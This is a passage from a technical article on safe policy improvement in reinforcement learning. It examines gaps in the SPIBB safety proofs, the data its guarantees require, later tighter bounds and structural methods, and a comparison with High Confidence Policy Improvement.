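The guarantee follows from applying this bound twice, once to the new policy and once to the baseline, which also belongs to Π_b. The new policy's true value could be below its estimate by up to 2e∧V_max/(1−γ), and the baseline's could be above its estimate by up to the same amount. The true gain is therefore at least the estimated gain minus 4e∧V_max/(1−γ).

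This last step is probably pessimistic. The two policies take rare actions with the same probabilities in every state, so many of their errors should be in the same direction, but the proof allows for errors in completely opposite directions.

### Where the proof is incomplete

The option argument needs data generated by the baseline, as Laroche and colleagues note in a footnote. If a uniformly random policy had collected the log, action 1 in the four-action state would follow an arrival 25% of the time instead of 10%. The pieces of the log would then be trials of a different option. (Experiments with such data come later.)

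A more serious problem is that the proof treats two different estimates as the same. The concentration result applies to estimates made by counting option outcomes in the log, but the algorithm computes its estimates from M̂, by combining the baseline's exact probabilities with the estimated transitions of each rare pair. The appendix uses the same symbol for both and gives no argument that they are close.

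The counted version and M̂ can easily differ. Suppose a well-observed action always leads to a state where the baseline draws a rare action b 10% of the time, and that in 20 visits it drew b three times. In the counted version, 15% of the option's trials pass through b, while in M̂ the figure is the correct 10%. So using M̂ can make the estimate better, but it can also make it much worse when rare actions are missing from the log.

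In one example, a run begins with a choice between stopping and continuing. Stopping gives a reward of 0.4 and ends the run. Continuing gives no reward and leads to a second state with a million actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.5, continuing has a value of 0.5. The baseline stops half the time and otherwise continues and picks one of the million actions at random, so its performance is 0.45.

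A log of two million runs contains about a million visits to the second state, and about 37% of the actions available there never appear. Averaging the logged returns gives continuing a value of exactly 0.5, because every run that continued went on to collect 1. But if M̂ treats an unseen action as ending the run without reward, the estimated value of the second state is only 0.63, and that of continuing is 0.32. On nearly every log of this size, Π_b-SPIBB would then switch to always stopping, and its performance would fall to 0.4. With N∧ = 900,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a ζ of about 0.01, while the actual loss is 0.05.

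So the theorem is false as stated under that convention for unseen actions. The formula depends only logarithmically on the number of actions, which is too weak to account for a large share of actions missing from the dataset.

The example is extreme, and the effect is small when states have few actions. If a state has K actions and the log contains n visits to it, the baseline's probability of choosing an unseen action there averages at most about K/(2.7n). For four actions and 100 visits, that bound is about 1.5%. The theorem may well hold in a corrected form, but it would need a bound on the error that rare and unseen pairs cause in M̂.

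The concentration step also has a smaller gap. Petrik and colleagues assume a given number of independent samples at each state-action pair. In a log of complete runs, the counts depend on where the runs went, and they determine which actions are rare and therefore where each option ends. In their appendix, Laroche and colleagues say only that the proof of this step is similar to the earlier one. Allowing for every possible count is a standard repair and loosens the bound only slightly. Allowing for every possible set of rare pairs in the crudest way would add |S||A| ln 2 to the logarithm, more than the |S| ln 2 already there.

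The value-based algorithm in the 2017 preprint does not have the problem with M̂. It replaces each rare action with a terminal reward equal to the average return that followed that action in the log, and both the algorithm and the proof use these averages. The error term is half as large, at 2e∧V_max/(1−γ), if e∧ now stands for the precision of all the estimates. However, even rare pairs need a minimum number of observations, which grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The baseline also has to take over for the rest of the run once the policy takes a rare action. A variant that kept the new policy in control had no guarantee.

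Later papers treat the Π_b-SPIBB theorem as proved. Simão and colleagues extend it to a baseline estimated from the log, and Wienhöft and colleagues derive tighter versions of it. Engelen and colleagues pool data from pairs that share the same transition probabilities and state that this does not affect the correctness proof. Galesloot and colleagues relied on the guarantee in 2026. Even *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, which refutes the safety claim for Soft-SPIBB, calls Π_b-SPIBB provably safe.

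### Why the proof does not cover Π_≤b-SPIBB

The final step of the proof would also work for Π_≤b-SPIBB, because Π_≤b contains the baseline, but the option step would not. A policy in Π_≤b may take a rare action at any rate from zero up to the baseline's, so what happens after a well-observed action depends on the policy, but the log only contains runs in which rare actions occurred at the baseline's rate. Π_≤b-SPIBB also decides whether to drop a rare action based on a poor estimate of that action's value.

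With enough rare actions, these mistakes add up. Suppose there is a single decision. Half the time, the baseline takes a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.4. The other half, it picks at random among 100,000 risky actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its performance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Suppose the log contains the safe action 100,000 times and each risky action once. With N∧ = 100,000, only the safe action is well observed. About half of the risky actions failed in their only trial, so Π_≤b-SPIBB drops them and gives their probability to the safe action, which now has a probability of 0.75. True performance falls to 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.425. In M̂, the remaining risky actions always succeed, so estimated performance rises from 0.45 to 0.55.

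The error term for this problem is about 0.07 with δ = 0.05, so subtracting the estimated gain of 0.10 gives a ζ of about −0.03. If the theorem applied to Π_≤b-SPIBB, it would guarantee an improvement of 0.03, but the policy is 0.025 worse than the baseline. A longer log would not help if the number of risky actions grew with it. Π_b-SPIBB returns the baseline here because only one action is well observed.

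In random MDPs with four actions per state, however, Laroche and colleagues found Π_≤b-SPIBB safe across all the baseline qualities and dataset sizes they compared, although it became slightly unsafe with a very good baseline when the threshold was too low. Errors can build up much less with four actions than with 100,000.

### An approximate guarantee about averages

Even when the Π_b-SPIBB theorem holds, the new policy can be worse than the baseline by up to ζ. It is guaranteed to be at least as good as the baseline, at the stated confidence, only if the estimated gain is at least as large as the error term. In experiments on random MDPs with a near-optimal baseline, Laroche and colleagues noted that some loss in the worst runs was consistent with the theory, which proves only approximate improvement.

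Like the 1%-CVaR, the probability δ covers only the risk of an unlucky log, not the risk that a particular run goes badly. Laroche and colleagues trace the first risk to parametric uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true transition probabilities and rewards, and the second to internal uncertainty, the randomness that remains even when the environment is fully known. The theorem addresses only parametric uncertainty. Suppose the baseline's return is 0.5 in every run, and a new policy's return is 1 in 51% of runs and 0 in the rest. The new policy is a safe improvement in the theorem's sense because its average return is 0.51, even though nearly half of its runs return nothing.

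### How the bound depends on the horizon

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is often called the horizon, because it is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 20 for γ = 0.95. It appears in the error term because a small error at each step can build up over that many steps.

For a fixed V_max, the error term is proportional to the horizon. If the horizon doubles, each state-action pair needs four times as many observations to keep the error term the same, because e∧ is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. This applies to problems like the gridworld, where the total reward is limited however long the run lasts.

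If the agent can receive a reward at every step, V_max may be as large as R_max/(1−γ). The error term then grows with the square of the horizon, and the required count grows with the horizon's fourth power. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 would multiply the count by 16, ignoring any change in the logarithm.

Simão and colleagues contrast the SPIBB bound, which grows linearly with the horizon for a fixed V_max, with importance sampling, whose variance can grow exponentially. Importance sampling reweights each run by multiplying one probability ratio per step, so a long run can have a very large weight. The SPIBB bound instead adds the errors from each step.

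## How many observations does the guarantee need, and can the number be cut?

The theorem gives no support for the threshold of N∧ = 20 that proved safe in the gridworld experiments of Laroche and colleagues. With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and V_max = 1, the error term is

(4/0.05) · √( (2/20) · ln(2·25·4·2²⁵/0.05) ) = 80 × 1.60 ≈ 128.

Returns in the gridworld lie between 0 and 1, and the baseline's performance is 0.4, so no policy can be worse than the baseline by more than 0.4. Every policy therefore meets a guarantee that the loss will stay below 128. Subtracting the estimated gain doesn't help, because that gain can't exceed 1.

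Solving the formula for N∧, and leaving out the estimated gain, gives the number of observations that a tolerance ζ requires:

N∧ = ( 32V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) ) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ).

A tolerance of 0.1 requires about 32.8 million observations per state-action pair. Even a tolerance of 0.4, the point at which the guarantee starts to exclude anything, requires about 2 million. SPIBB needs these counts only for the pairs where it changes the policy, but the baseline may seldom try the pairs worth changing. If the baseline takes an action 1% of the time in some state, the log must contain about 3.3 billion visits to that state before the action reaches the 0.1 threshold.

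Most of this number comes from the horizon and the tolerance. In the gridworld, the first factor of the formula, which depends on them, is 1.28 million, while the logarithm is only 25.6. A better concentration inequality can shrink the logarithm, but even if it fell to 1, the guarantee would still require 1.28 million observations per pair.

Changes to the first factor would have a larger effect. The count scales with the square of the error term, so removing the factor of 2 that Laroche and colleagues suspect is unnecessary would cut the required number of observations by three quarters, to about 8.2 million.

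### The threshold as a tuned setting

In practice, the user sets N∧ before running the algorithm, and Laroche and colleagues call it a hyper-parameter. The evidence that low values are safe comes from repeated simulations, not from the theorem.

This is a problem for anyone who has only logged data. In a simulation, the researcher can measure the true performance of every policy and pick the threshold that works best. A hospital can't do this, so it would have to use a threshold chosen on simulated problems and hope that they resemble its own.

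### A river with a waterfall

Scholl and colleagues made a similar calculation in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, using the Wet Chicken benchmark, in which a boat drifts down a river toward a waterfall. The reward rises as the boat nears the edge, but a boat that goes over restarts upstream. There are 25 positions on the river and five actions.

They wanted a guarantee that the new policy would be at most 8 worse than the baseline. With γ = 0.95, V_max ≈ 20 and a stated δ of 0.05, they reported a required threshold of N∧ = 1,832,114. They concluded that Π_b-SPIBB would return the baseline unless the log held far more than 10 million observations. They considered that unreasonable for such a small problem, so they left the algorithm out of their test of safety bounds.

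Their figure contains a slip. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives

(32 × 20² / (8² × 0.05²)) · ln(2·25·5·2²⁵/0.05) = 80,000 × 25.85 ≈ 2.07 million.

The reported number matches δ = 0.95, so the paper probably uses the confidence level in place of the failure probability. The printed formula also has V_max where it should have V_max², and as printed it would give only about 103,000. Neither error affects the conclusion, because the correct threshold is 13% higher than the one the paper rejects.

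A tolerance of 8 is also loose for this problem. The baseline in their test had a performance of 29.5, so the guarantee would have ensured only a performance of at least 21.5, slightly above the 20.7 achieved by a policy that paddles at random. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the threshold for performance on the same river, they chose N∧ = 7, for which the error term is about 4,300.

### Splitting each transition into two-way branches

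The logarithm in the formula contains 2^|S| because the proof has to cover every possible set of next states. The required number of observations therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues aim to remove this dependence by rewriting the environment so that every action has at most two possible outcomes.

Suppose an action leads to state 1 with probability 0.5, to state 2 with probability 0.3 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. In the rewritten model, the action leads to state 1 or to an auxiliary state, each with probability 0.5. From the auxiliary state, the process moves to state 2 with probability 0.6 or to state 3 with probability 0.4. The overall probabilities are unchanged, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The auxiliary state gives no reward and applies no discount, so every policy keeps its value.

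The same rewriting works on the logged data. If the action occurs 100 times and leads to the three states 50, 30 and 20 times, the first branch splits the 100 cases into 50 and 50, and the second splits the remaining 50 into 30 and 20. The rewriting adds no information and appears only in the proof, so the algorithm still runs on the original data.

An action with k possible next states needs k − 2 auxiliary states, so the rewritten model has at most |S|²|A| states. The larger number of states adds little because it appears only inside the logarithm, while the term 2^|S| shrinks to 2² = 4. The new error bound is

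ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ) ) − [ρ(π,M̂) − ρ(π_b,M̂)],

and the required count, again without the estimated gain, is

N∧ = ( 32V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) ) · ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ).

For the gridworld, the logarithm falls from 25.6 to ln(1,600,000) = 14.3, and the required count for a tolerance of 0.1 falls from 32.8 million to 18.3 million. With four actions, the new formula gives a lower count whenever there are seven or more states. The original formula gives a lower count only when there are few states and many actions.

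### A tighter interval for two outcomes

Once every branch has only two outcomes, a single number p determines each branch's probabilities, as in a series of coin tosses. Wienhöft and colleagues therefore replace the general concentration inequality with a confidence interval calculated specifically for two-outcome data.

They start by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k₁ observations of one outcome and k₂ of the other, the probability distribution for p is a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. It is narrow when there are many observations, and for a given number of observations it is widest when the two outcomes are equally frequent. The width in that worst case gives the bound

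ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) · ( 1 − 2I⁻¹(N∧/2 + 1, N∧/2 + 1) ) − [ρ(π,M̂) − ρ(π_b,M̂)].

Here I⁻¹ is the inverse incomplete beta function. It returns the point below which the beta distribution has a given probability, in this case δ/(2|S|²|A|²). The division by |S|²|A|² spreads the permitted failure probability over all the branches, and the 2 splits it between the two ends of the interval. (The theorem as printed omits the 2 in front of I⁻¹, but the summary table and the proof include it.)

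No closed-form formula gives N∧ for a chosen ζ, so the user searches for the smallest count that satisfies the bound. For large counts, the beta distribution is nearly normal, so N∧ can be estimated by hand. In the gridworld, the probability beyond each end of the interval may be 0.0000025, which corresponds to 4.56 standard deviations. The width is then about 4.56/√N∧. For a tolerance of 0.1, the width must be at most 0.1/80 = 0.00125, so N∧ must be about 13.3 million.

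The table gives the required observations per pair for four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and V_max = 1.

| Bound | 25 states, ζ = 0.4 | 25 states, ζ = 0.1 | 100 states, ζ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 2.0 million | 32.8 million | 101 million |
| Two-successor | 1.1 million | 18.3 million | 21.8 million |
| Beta | 0.8 million | 13.3 million | 16.7 million |

The savings increase with problem size, because quadrupling the number of states triples the original requirement but raises the other two by only a fifth to a quarter. Wienhöft and colleagues write that the two-successor bound already cuts the requirement by a factor of ten at around 100 states. With the δ of 0.1 they used for this comparison, their formulas give a factor of 4.8 at that size, reaching ten at about 250 states. They acknowledge that requiring more than 10 million observations per pair is infeasible in practice.

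Their proof also has a gap. It treats the steps out of auxiliary states as rare actions, so an option that starts with a well-observed action continues through them until it reaches a real state. Such an option can have as many outcomes as the original action, but the proof applies the two-outcome inequality to it.

Suppose a problem has 100 states and four actions, one action leads to all 100 states with equal probability, and the log contains that action 10,000 times. The observed frequencies will typically differ from the true probabilities by a total of about 0.08, while the two-outcome inequality allows only 0.058. The final bound may still be correct, because errors for individual next states partly cancel when the model averages over their values, but proving this would require a different argument.

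### Three benchmarks with matched thresholds

Since none of the bounds is usable at realistic sample sizes, Wienhöft and colleagues tested them indirectly. They chose a threshold for ordinary SPIBB and used the original theorem to compute the corresponding ζ. They found the lower thresholds at which the two-successor and beta bounds give the same ζ, and ran the same SPIBB algorithm with each of the three thresholds.

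In the gridworld with δ = 0.05, an original threshold of 100 corresponds to a two-successor threshold of 56 and a beta threshold of 28.

They used three benchmarks:

- **Gridworld**, with the same baseline as in the original experiments.
- **Wet Chicken**, with a baseline that they trained by Q-learning and then randomised.
- **Resource Gathering**, a problem with 376 states in which an agent collects gold and gems and brings them home. The baseline was the optimal policy, altered to take each other action with a probability of one in 100,000.

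The results are the mean and the averages of the worst 10% and worst 1% of 1,000 runs at each dataset size. On all three benchmarks, the lower thresholds let the policy improve and approach the optimum with less data. The beta threshold needed the least data. In the gridworld, it began to beat the baseline with about half as much data as ordinary SPIBB needed. Basic RL was unreliable on every benchmark, and its worst runs fell well below the baseline at several dataset sizes.

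These results show that SPIBB can work with lower thresholds, but a user could also have lowered the threshold by hand. They provide little evidence about the new bounds, because the guarantees that the three thresholds share are too loose to rule out any possible loss. In the gridworld, an original threshold of 100 gives a ζ of about 57 before subtracting the estimated gain, while the largest possible loss is 0.4.

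At lower thresholds, the matching no longer works. The original bound gives an error term of 128 for N∧ = 20. The beta interval cannot be wider than 1, so its error term cannot exceed 80, even with no data. The matched beta threshold would therefore be zero, which turns SPIBB into Basic RL.

### Environments described by separate features

Knowledge about the environment can also reduce the need for data. SPIBB normally estimates every state-action pair separately, as if observations in one state contained no information about any other. In many problems, a state is a combination of features, and each feature depends on only a few of the others. A model that uses this structure is called a factored MDP.

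A machine described by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a valve is open or a motor is hot, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so an ordinary model needs more than a million transition probabilities for each action. If the next value of each feature depends only on the action and the current values of two features, each feature needs four probabilities per action, one for each combination of those two values. The ten features then need 40 in total.

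Each observation also becomes more useful. A record of what happened to the motor when the valve was open and the pump was off applies to all 256 states with that combination. But the errors for the ten features can add up, so the estimate for each feature has to be more accurate than the final model needs to be.

Simão and Spaan (2019) built this idea into SPIBB in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*. Their bound grows linearly with the number of parameters in the factored model instead of the number of states. In their experiments, the factored algorithm could improve the policy with up to about ten times fewer samples than the ordinary version.

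This approach requires the user to know which features affect which. A follow-up, *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (Simão and Spaan, 2019), removes that requirement by estimating the dependencies from the data. It presents two algorithms that learn the structure in different ways, proves safety guarantees for both, and compares them with the earlier algorithm, which receives the correct structure in advance.

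### Transitions that share the same probabilities

Engelen and colleagues use a different kind of knowledge. Their method applies when the user knows that some transition probabilities are equal but doesn't know their values. For instance, a robot on a slippery floor may have the same chance of slipping wherever it stands.

The user labels each transition with a parameter or a formula, such as p for moving as intended and (1−p)/3 for each of the other three directions. If two state-action pairs have the same set of labels, the algorithm pools their data to estimate their probabilities and compares their combined count with N∧. A pair that occurs only twice in the log can then qualify as well observed, because other pairs provide evidence about the same probabilities.

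In their version of the gridworld, all 100 state-action pairs share the single parameter p. If observations from all the pairs could be pooled, the 13.3 million that the beta bound requires for a tolerance of 0.1 would be enough for the whole gridworld, an average of about 133,000 per pair. This hundredfold reduction is far larger than the tighter inequalities achieve, but 13.3 million is still a large number of observations for a grid of 25 squares.

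They also designed a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent favours the move that would have beaten the player's previous one. After the player chooses rock, for example, the opponent plays paper with probability 0.4 and rock and scissors with probability 0.3 each. The model has 1,321 states and three actions, so it has 3,963 state-action pairs, but only nine parameters describe the opponent's behaviour.

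A separate technique removes actions before the algorithm looks at any data. For each state, it calculates the value that the best play could secure if every chance event went as badly as possible, and the value that each action could achieve if they all went as well as possible. If an action's best-case value is lower than the state's worst-case value, no optimal policy uses that action, so the algorithm can delete it. The technique needs the rewards and a list of possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

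Engelen and colleagues ran 1,024 repetitions on each of five benchmarks, mostly with N∧ = 200:

| Benchmark | States | Actions | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | pooling |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | pooling |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | deleting actions |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | both |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | 3 | pooling |

Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in the gridworld and in rock-paper-scissors. Deleting actions reduced it by up to a factor of 100 where it applied, and combining the two methods worked best in Taxi. A more exact way of finding actions to delete, using software that checks whether a system of equations and inequalities has a solution, was judged impractical. One such program took six hours to establish that a single gridworld pair could not be deleted, and another had not finished after twelve.

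In Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, the averages of the worst runs also fell further below the baseline with pooling than without it. When many pairs share one estimate, an unlucky sample distorts the estimate for all of them. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors lessened this problem while preserving the reduction in data needed.

Engelen and colleagues point out that all these losses were within the tolerance ζ that the theory allows. But for rock-paper-scissors, that tolerance was 41.36 with N∧ = 200 and 19.09 with N∧ = 1,000. The player gains or loses one point per round, so winning all 20 rounds and losing all 20 differ by only 40 points.

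Expected scores vary much less than that. Against this opponent, the best move wins with probability 0.4 and loses with probability 0.3, for an expected gain of 0.1 points per round. The worst move has an expected loss of 0.1. If the opponent's bias is equally strong after every move, the best and worst policies differ by only about 4 points over the whole game. A tolerance of 19.09 would therefore allow the best possible policy to be replaced with the worst.

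Pooling also requires correct labels. If two pooled transitions actually have different probabilities, the combined estimate settles on an average of the two, and a longer log will not correct it. Pooling also poses a difficulty for the original proof, which relies on N∧ trials of each whole option. Two pairs can have identical transition probabilities but lead to different states, where the baseline draws different rare actions. The trials of their options then cannot be combined, even though their transition counts can.

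## How does SPIBB compare with importance-sampling tests?

SPIBB limits which policies the search may return, and its guarantee is meant to cover all of them at once. High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI) lets any learning method propose a policy, then tests only that policy on held-out data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced the method two years before the first SPIBB preprint.

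### Testing one candidate on held-out runs

The user chooses a minimum performance, normally that of the baseline, and a probability δ of accepting a policy that falls below it. HCPI then has five steps:

1. Put a fifth of the logged runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Reweight the returns in the test set to estimate how the candidate would have performed.
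4. Compute a lower confidence bound on that performance.
5. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

The test set must play no part in choosing the candidate. If the user tested two candidates on the same runs and accepted either one that passed, the chance of accepting a bad policy could be as high as 2δ, and a real search involves far more than two candidates.

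The reweighting in step 3 is called importance sampling. Each logged run gets the weight

w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t),

the product over all its steps of the candidate's probability for the logged action divided by the baseline's. If the candidate would produce a run twice as often as the baseline did, that run's return counts double. The average of weight times return is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, provided that the baseline sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. If it doesn't, the estimate is too low, at least when returns cannot be negative.

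The probability of a whole run also depends on the environment's transition probabilities, but these are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so HCPI needs no model of the environment. It does need the baseline's action probabilities, which are the denominators in the formula. SPIBB needs them too, although Laroche and colleagues write that methods like HCPI assume knowledge of the baseline's performance instead of the baseline policy.

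Thomas and colleagues give three ways to compute the lower bound:

- A concentration inequality, which caps very large weighted returns before averaging them. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so capping can only lower the average, and the bound stays valid without further assumptions.
- Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. This becomes reasonable with enough runs.
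- A bootstrap in the statistical sense, which resamples the weighted returns 2,000 times to see how much their average varies.

"High Confidence Policy Improvement" compares a concentration bound, a t-test and a bootstrap on samples from a skewed distribution similar to that of importance-weighted returns, using 100,000 trials and a permitted error rate of 5%. The concentration bound was far too cautious, with no errors in any trial. The t-test was cautious with few samples and approached the 5% rate with more, while the bootstrap stayed near 5% throughout.

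They then ran HCPI with δ = 0.05 on a 4×4 gridworld, on Mountain Car (a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill) and on a simulation of targeted advertising built from a large company's data. On Mountain Car, the concentration bound allowed an improvement after 900 runs. Limiting the candidate to a mixture with the initial policy reduced this to 400. When the procedure was repeated as new data arrived, the bootstrap produced improvements from as few as 50 runs. HCPI never accepted a bad policy on the gridworld or in advertising, and accepted one in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car.

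Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) put the chance of at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Its errata (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ, which is 50% after ten rounds with δ = 0.05.

### How the weights grow with the length of a run

Suppose a run has T steps, the agent takes action A or B at each step, and the return is the fraction of steps on which it took A. The baseline takes each action half the time, so its performance is 0.5. The candidate takes A with probability 0.8, so its performance is 0.8.

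Each A in a logged run multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each B multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With 20 steps, a typical run with ten of each has a weight of about 0.01, and a run with 20 A's has a weight of about 12,000. The weights average 1, but runs with at least 16 A's make up only 0.6% of the log and account for 63% of the expected total weight, so in a log of 1,000 runs, the estimate depends mainly on about six.

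The average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36 for one step and 1.36^T for T steps. That is 22 for 10 steps, 469 for 20 and 4.8 million for 50.

HCPI can reduce the variance by testing a candidate closer to the baseline. If the candidate takes A with probability 0.65, halfway between the baseline and the original candidate, the average squared weight is only 1.09^T. The gain is then 0.15 instead of 0.3, but confirming it takes much less data.

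The table shows roughly how many runs the test set needs for a t-test with δ = 0.05 to confirm that the candidate beats 0.5, if the estimate is exactly right. It also shows how many logged runs SPIBB's theorem needs to rule out any loss at the same δ. The SPIBB figures treat T as the horizon 1/(1−γ), set V_max to 1 and subtract the 0.5 gain estimated for always taking A.

| Steps per run | HCPI, A at 0.65 | HCPI, A at 0.8 | SPIBB theorem, 1 state | SPIBB theorem, 25 states |
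|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 560 | 13,000 | 1.6 million |
| 20 | 360 | 12,500 | 26,000 | 3.2 million |
| 50 | 5,400 | 127 million | 65,000 | 8.0 million |

The amount of data HCPI needs grows exponentially with the length of a run but doesn't depend on the number of states. The amount SPIBB needs is proportional to the length of a run in this example, and it grows quickly with the number of states because the theorem requires enough observations in each state. HCPI therefore has the advantage when runs are short and there are many states, and SPIBB has it when runs are long and there are few.

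Laroche and colleagues give the exponential growth as a reason to prefer SPIBB. They cite *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, 2017), which makes the slightly weaker claim that the amount of data importance sampling requires can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The rate depends on how far the candidate departs from the baseline, as the two HCPI columns show.

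### The version of HCPI in the SPIBB experiments

Laroche and colleagues wrote their own implementation of HCPI for their benchmarks. It first learns a policy from the training data with an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning. It then mixes this policy with the baseline in steps of 10%, which gives eleven candidates, from the learned policy alone to the baseline alone. Finally, it uses the test data to compute a lower bound on each candidate's performance and returns the candidate with the highest bound.

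They tried three ways of estimating performance:

- Global importance sampling multiplies the whole return by the weight of the whole run.
- Local importance sampling presumably weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so early rewards avoid the variance of later decisions.
- The doubly robust method starts from a model's value estimates and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors.

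All three performed about equally well on the gridworld. The experiments used only the t-test for the lower bound, because the concentration inequality was judged too conservative and the bootstrap too slow. The bootstrap had needed the least data in the original HCPI experiments.

They also tried values of δ from 0.1 to 1. The best average performance came with δ = 1, but this was very unsafe on small datasets, so they chose δ = 0.9 as the best compromise. With δ = 0.9, the "lower bound" has a confidence level of only 10%. Their formula for it is

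average − (standard deviation/√n) · t,

where n is the number of test runs and t is the point below which a t-distribution has probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, t is about 1.64, so the bound lies below the average. For δ = 0.9, t is about −1.28, so the bound lies above the average by 1.28 standard errors. If two candidates have the same estimated performance, the program therefore prefers the one with the more uncertain estimate, which is the opposite of a safety test.

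Even so, this version of HCPI was nearly safe on the gridworld, which may be because of the weights. In the earlier example, the baseline takes action B only once in 1,000 decisions. If B's single lucky trial falls in the training data, the learned policy always takes B. The test data then contain only A, which this policy never takes, so every weight is zero. Its estimated performance and the standard deviation are both zero, so adding 1.28 standard errors makes no difference. Each mixture scores lower than the baseline, so HCPI keeps the baseline.

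### Two benchmarks with known answers

The first benchmark is the 5×5 gridworld from the earlier sections (baseline 0.4, optimum 0.6), with logs of 10 to 10,000 runs.

A single small grid could favour one method by chance, so the second benchmark generates a new random MDP for every repetition. Each has 50 states and four actions, and each action can lead to four different states. (An appendix gives 25 states, but the main text and the later Soft-SPIBB paper both give 50.) The only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, which the generator places in the hardest state to reach. The best policy's performance averages about 0.6, which corresponds to reaching the goal in about ten steps with γ = 0.95.

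The quality of the baseline depends on a parameter η between 0.1 and 0.9:

ρ(π_b,M*) = η · ρ(π*,M*) + (1−η) · ρ(π̃,M*),

where π* is the best policy and π̃ chooses actions uniformly at random. To build such a baseline, the generator first softens the best policy until its performance lies halfway between the target and the optimum. It then picks states at random and moves a probability of 0.1 from the best action to another action, until performance falls to the target. The resulting baseline has isolated mistakes that a learner can find and correct.

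Because every repetition has a different MDP, the results are on a common scale:

(ρ(π,M*) − ρ(π_b,M*)) / (ρ(π*,M*) − ρ(π_b,M*)).

The baseline scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. This scale magnifies losses when the baseline is good. Suppose the best policy has a performance of 0.6 and the random policy has 0.2. With η = 0.9, the baseline has 0.56, so a score of −0.5 means a performance of 0.54.

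### SPIBB, Basic RL and HCPI on the benchmarks

On the gridworld, HCPI was more conservative than Basic RL with small logs and slightly better with large ones, but its average performance stayed well below the optimum. Both SPIBB variants averaged higher than HCPI, and Π_≤b-SPIBB did better than Π_b-SPIBB. In the worst 1% of runs, Π_≤b-SPIBB stayed above the baseline, Π_b-SPIBB did slightly worse, HCPI came close to the baseline, and Basic RL did far worse than the others.

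HCPI's low average on large logs is partly due to how the program chose its candidates. It could return only a mixture of the baseline and a policy from ordinary learning, and ordinary learning fell well short of the optimum on this grid. The learner also had less data, because part of the log was used for the test. An average run under the baseline also takes about 18 steps (0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.4), long enough for the importance weights to vary widely.

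On the random MDPs, the ranking depended on the baseline. With a poor baseline (η = 0.1), Basic RL did well, while SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets but caught up on larger ones. With a very good baseline (η = 0.9) and a threshold of N∧ = 10, Π_≤b-SPIBB had the best average performance, and Basic RL was close behind Π_b-SPIBB. In the worst 1% of runs, HCPI and Basic RL were unsafe, and only the two SPIBB variants were safe.

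Nadjahi and colleagues repeated the test with η = 0.9 in their Soft-SPIBB paper but changed the environment. After generating the baseline, they added a second goal at a random location, also with a reward of 1. The original goal is the hardest state to reach, so the new one is always easier to reach, and a policy that heads for it can improve substantially on the baseline. Basic RL now had one of the two best averages but was still unsafe, while the SPIBB methods were safe. HCPI performed so poorly that they did not discuss it further.

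Both papers plot these results as curves and heatmaps without tables of values, so the size of HCPI's disadvantage is harder to judge than the ranking. With 100,000 repetitions, chance is unlikely to explain any visible difference.

### How much the comparison can show

SPIBB's developers ran both comparisons and wrote the HCPI code themselves. They reported the setting that suited HCPI best, but they tuned it knowing the true performance of every policy. HCPI is meant to be used with δ set by the user according to the risk they can accept, and Thomas and colleagues present the lack of settings that require expert tuning as one of its main advantages.

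Neither HCPI nor SPIBB had a useful guarantee in these experiments. HCPI lacked one because it used δ = 0.9 and compared up to ten mixtures on the same test data. For SPIBB with N∧ = 10, the error term in its theorem is about 236 on the random MDPs, where no return can exceed 1. The benchmarks therefore compare the two as practical methods with settings that came from simulation, and SPIBB was clearly better in that comparison.

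A comparison of guarantees might well favour HCPI. If both methods had to meet their formal conditions with δ = 0.05, Π_b-SPIBB would return the baseline on every log in the gridworld experiment. Even a tolerance of 0.4 requires about 2 million observations of each state-action pair, and the largest logs contain about 180,000 observations in total (10,000 runs of about 18 steps). HCPI can certify an improvement with far less data when the runs are short or the change is small, as it did on Mountain Car.

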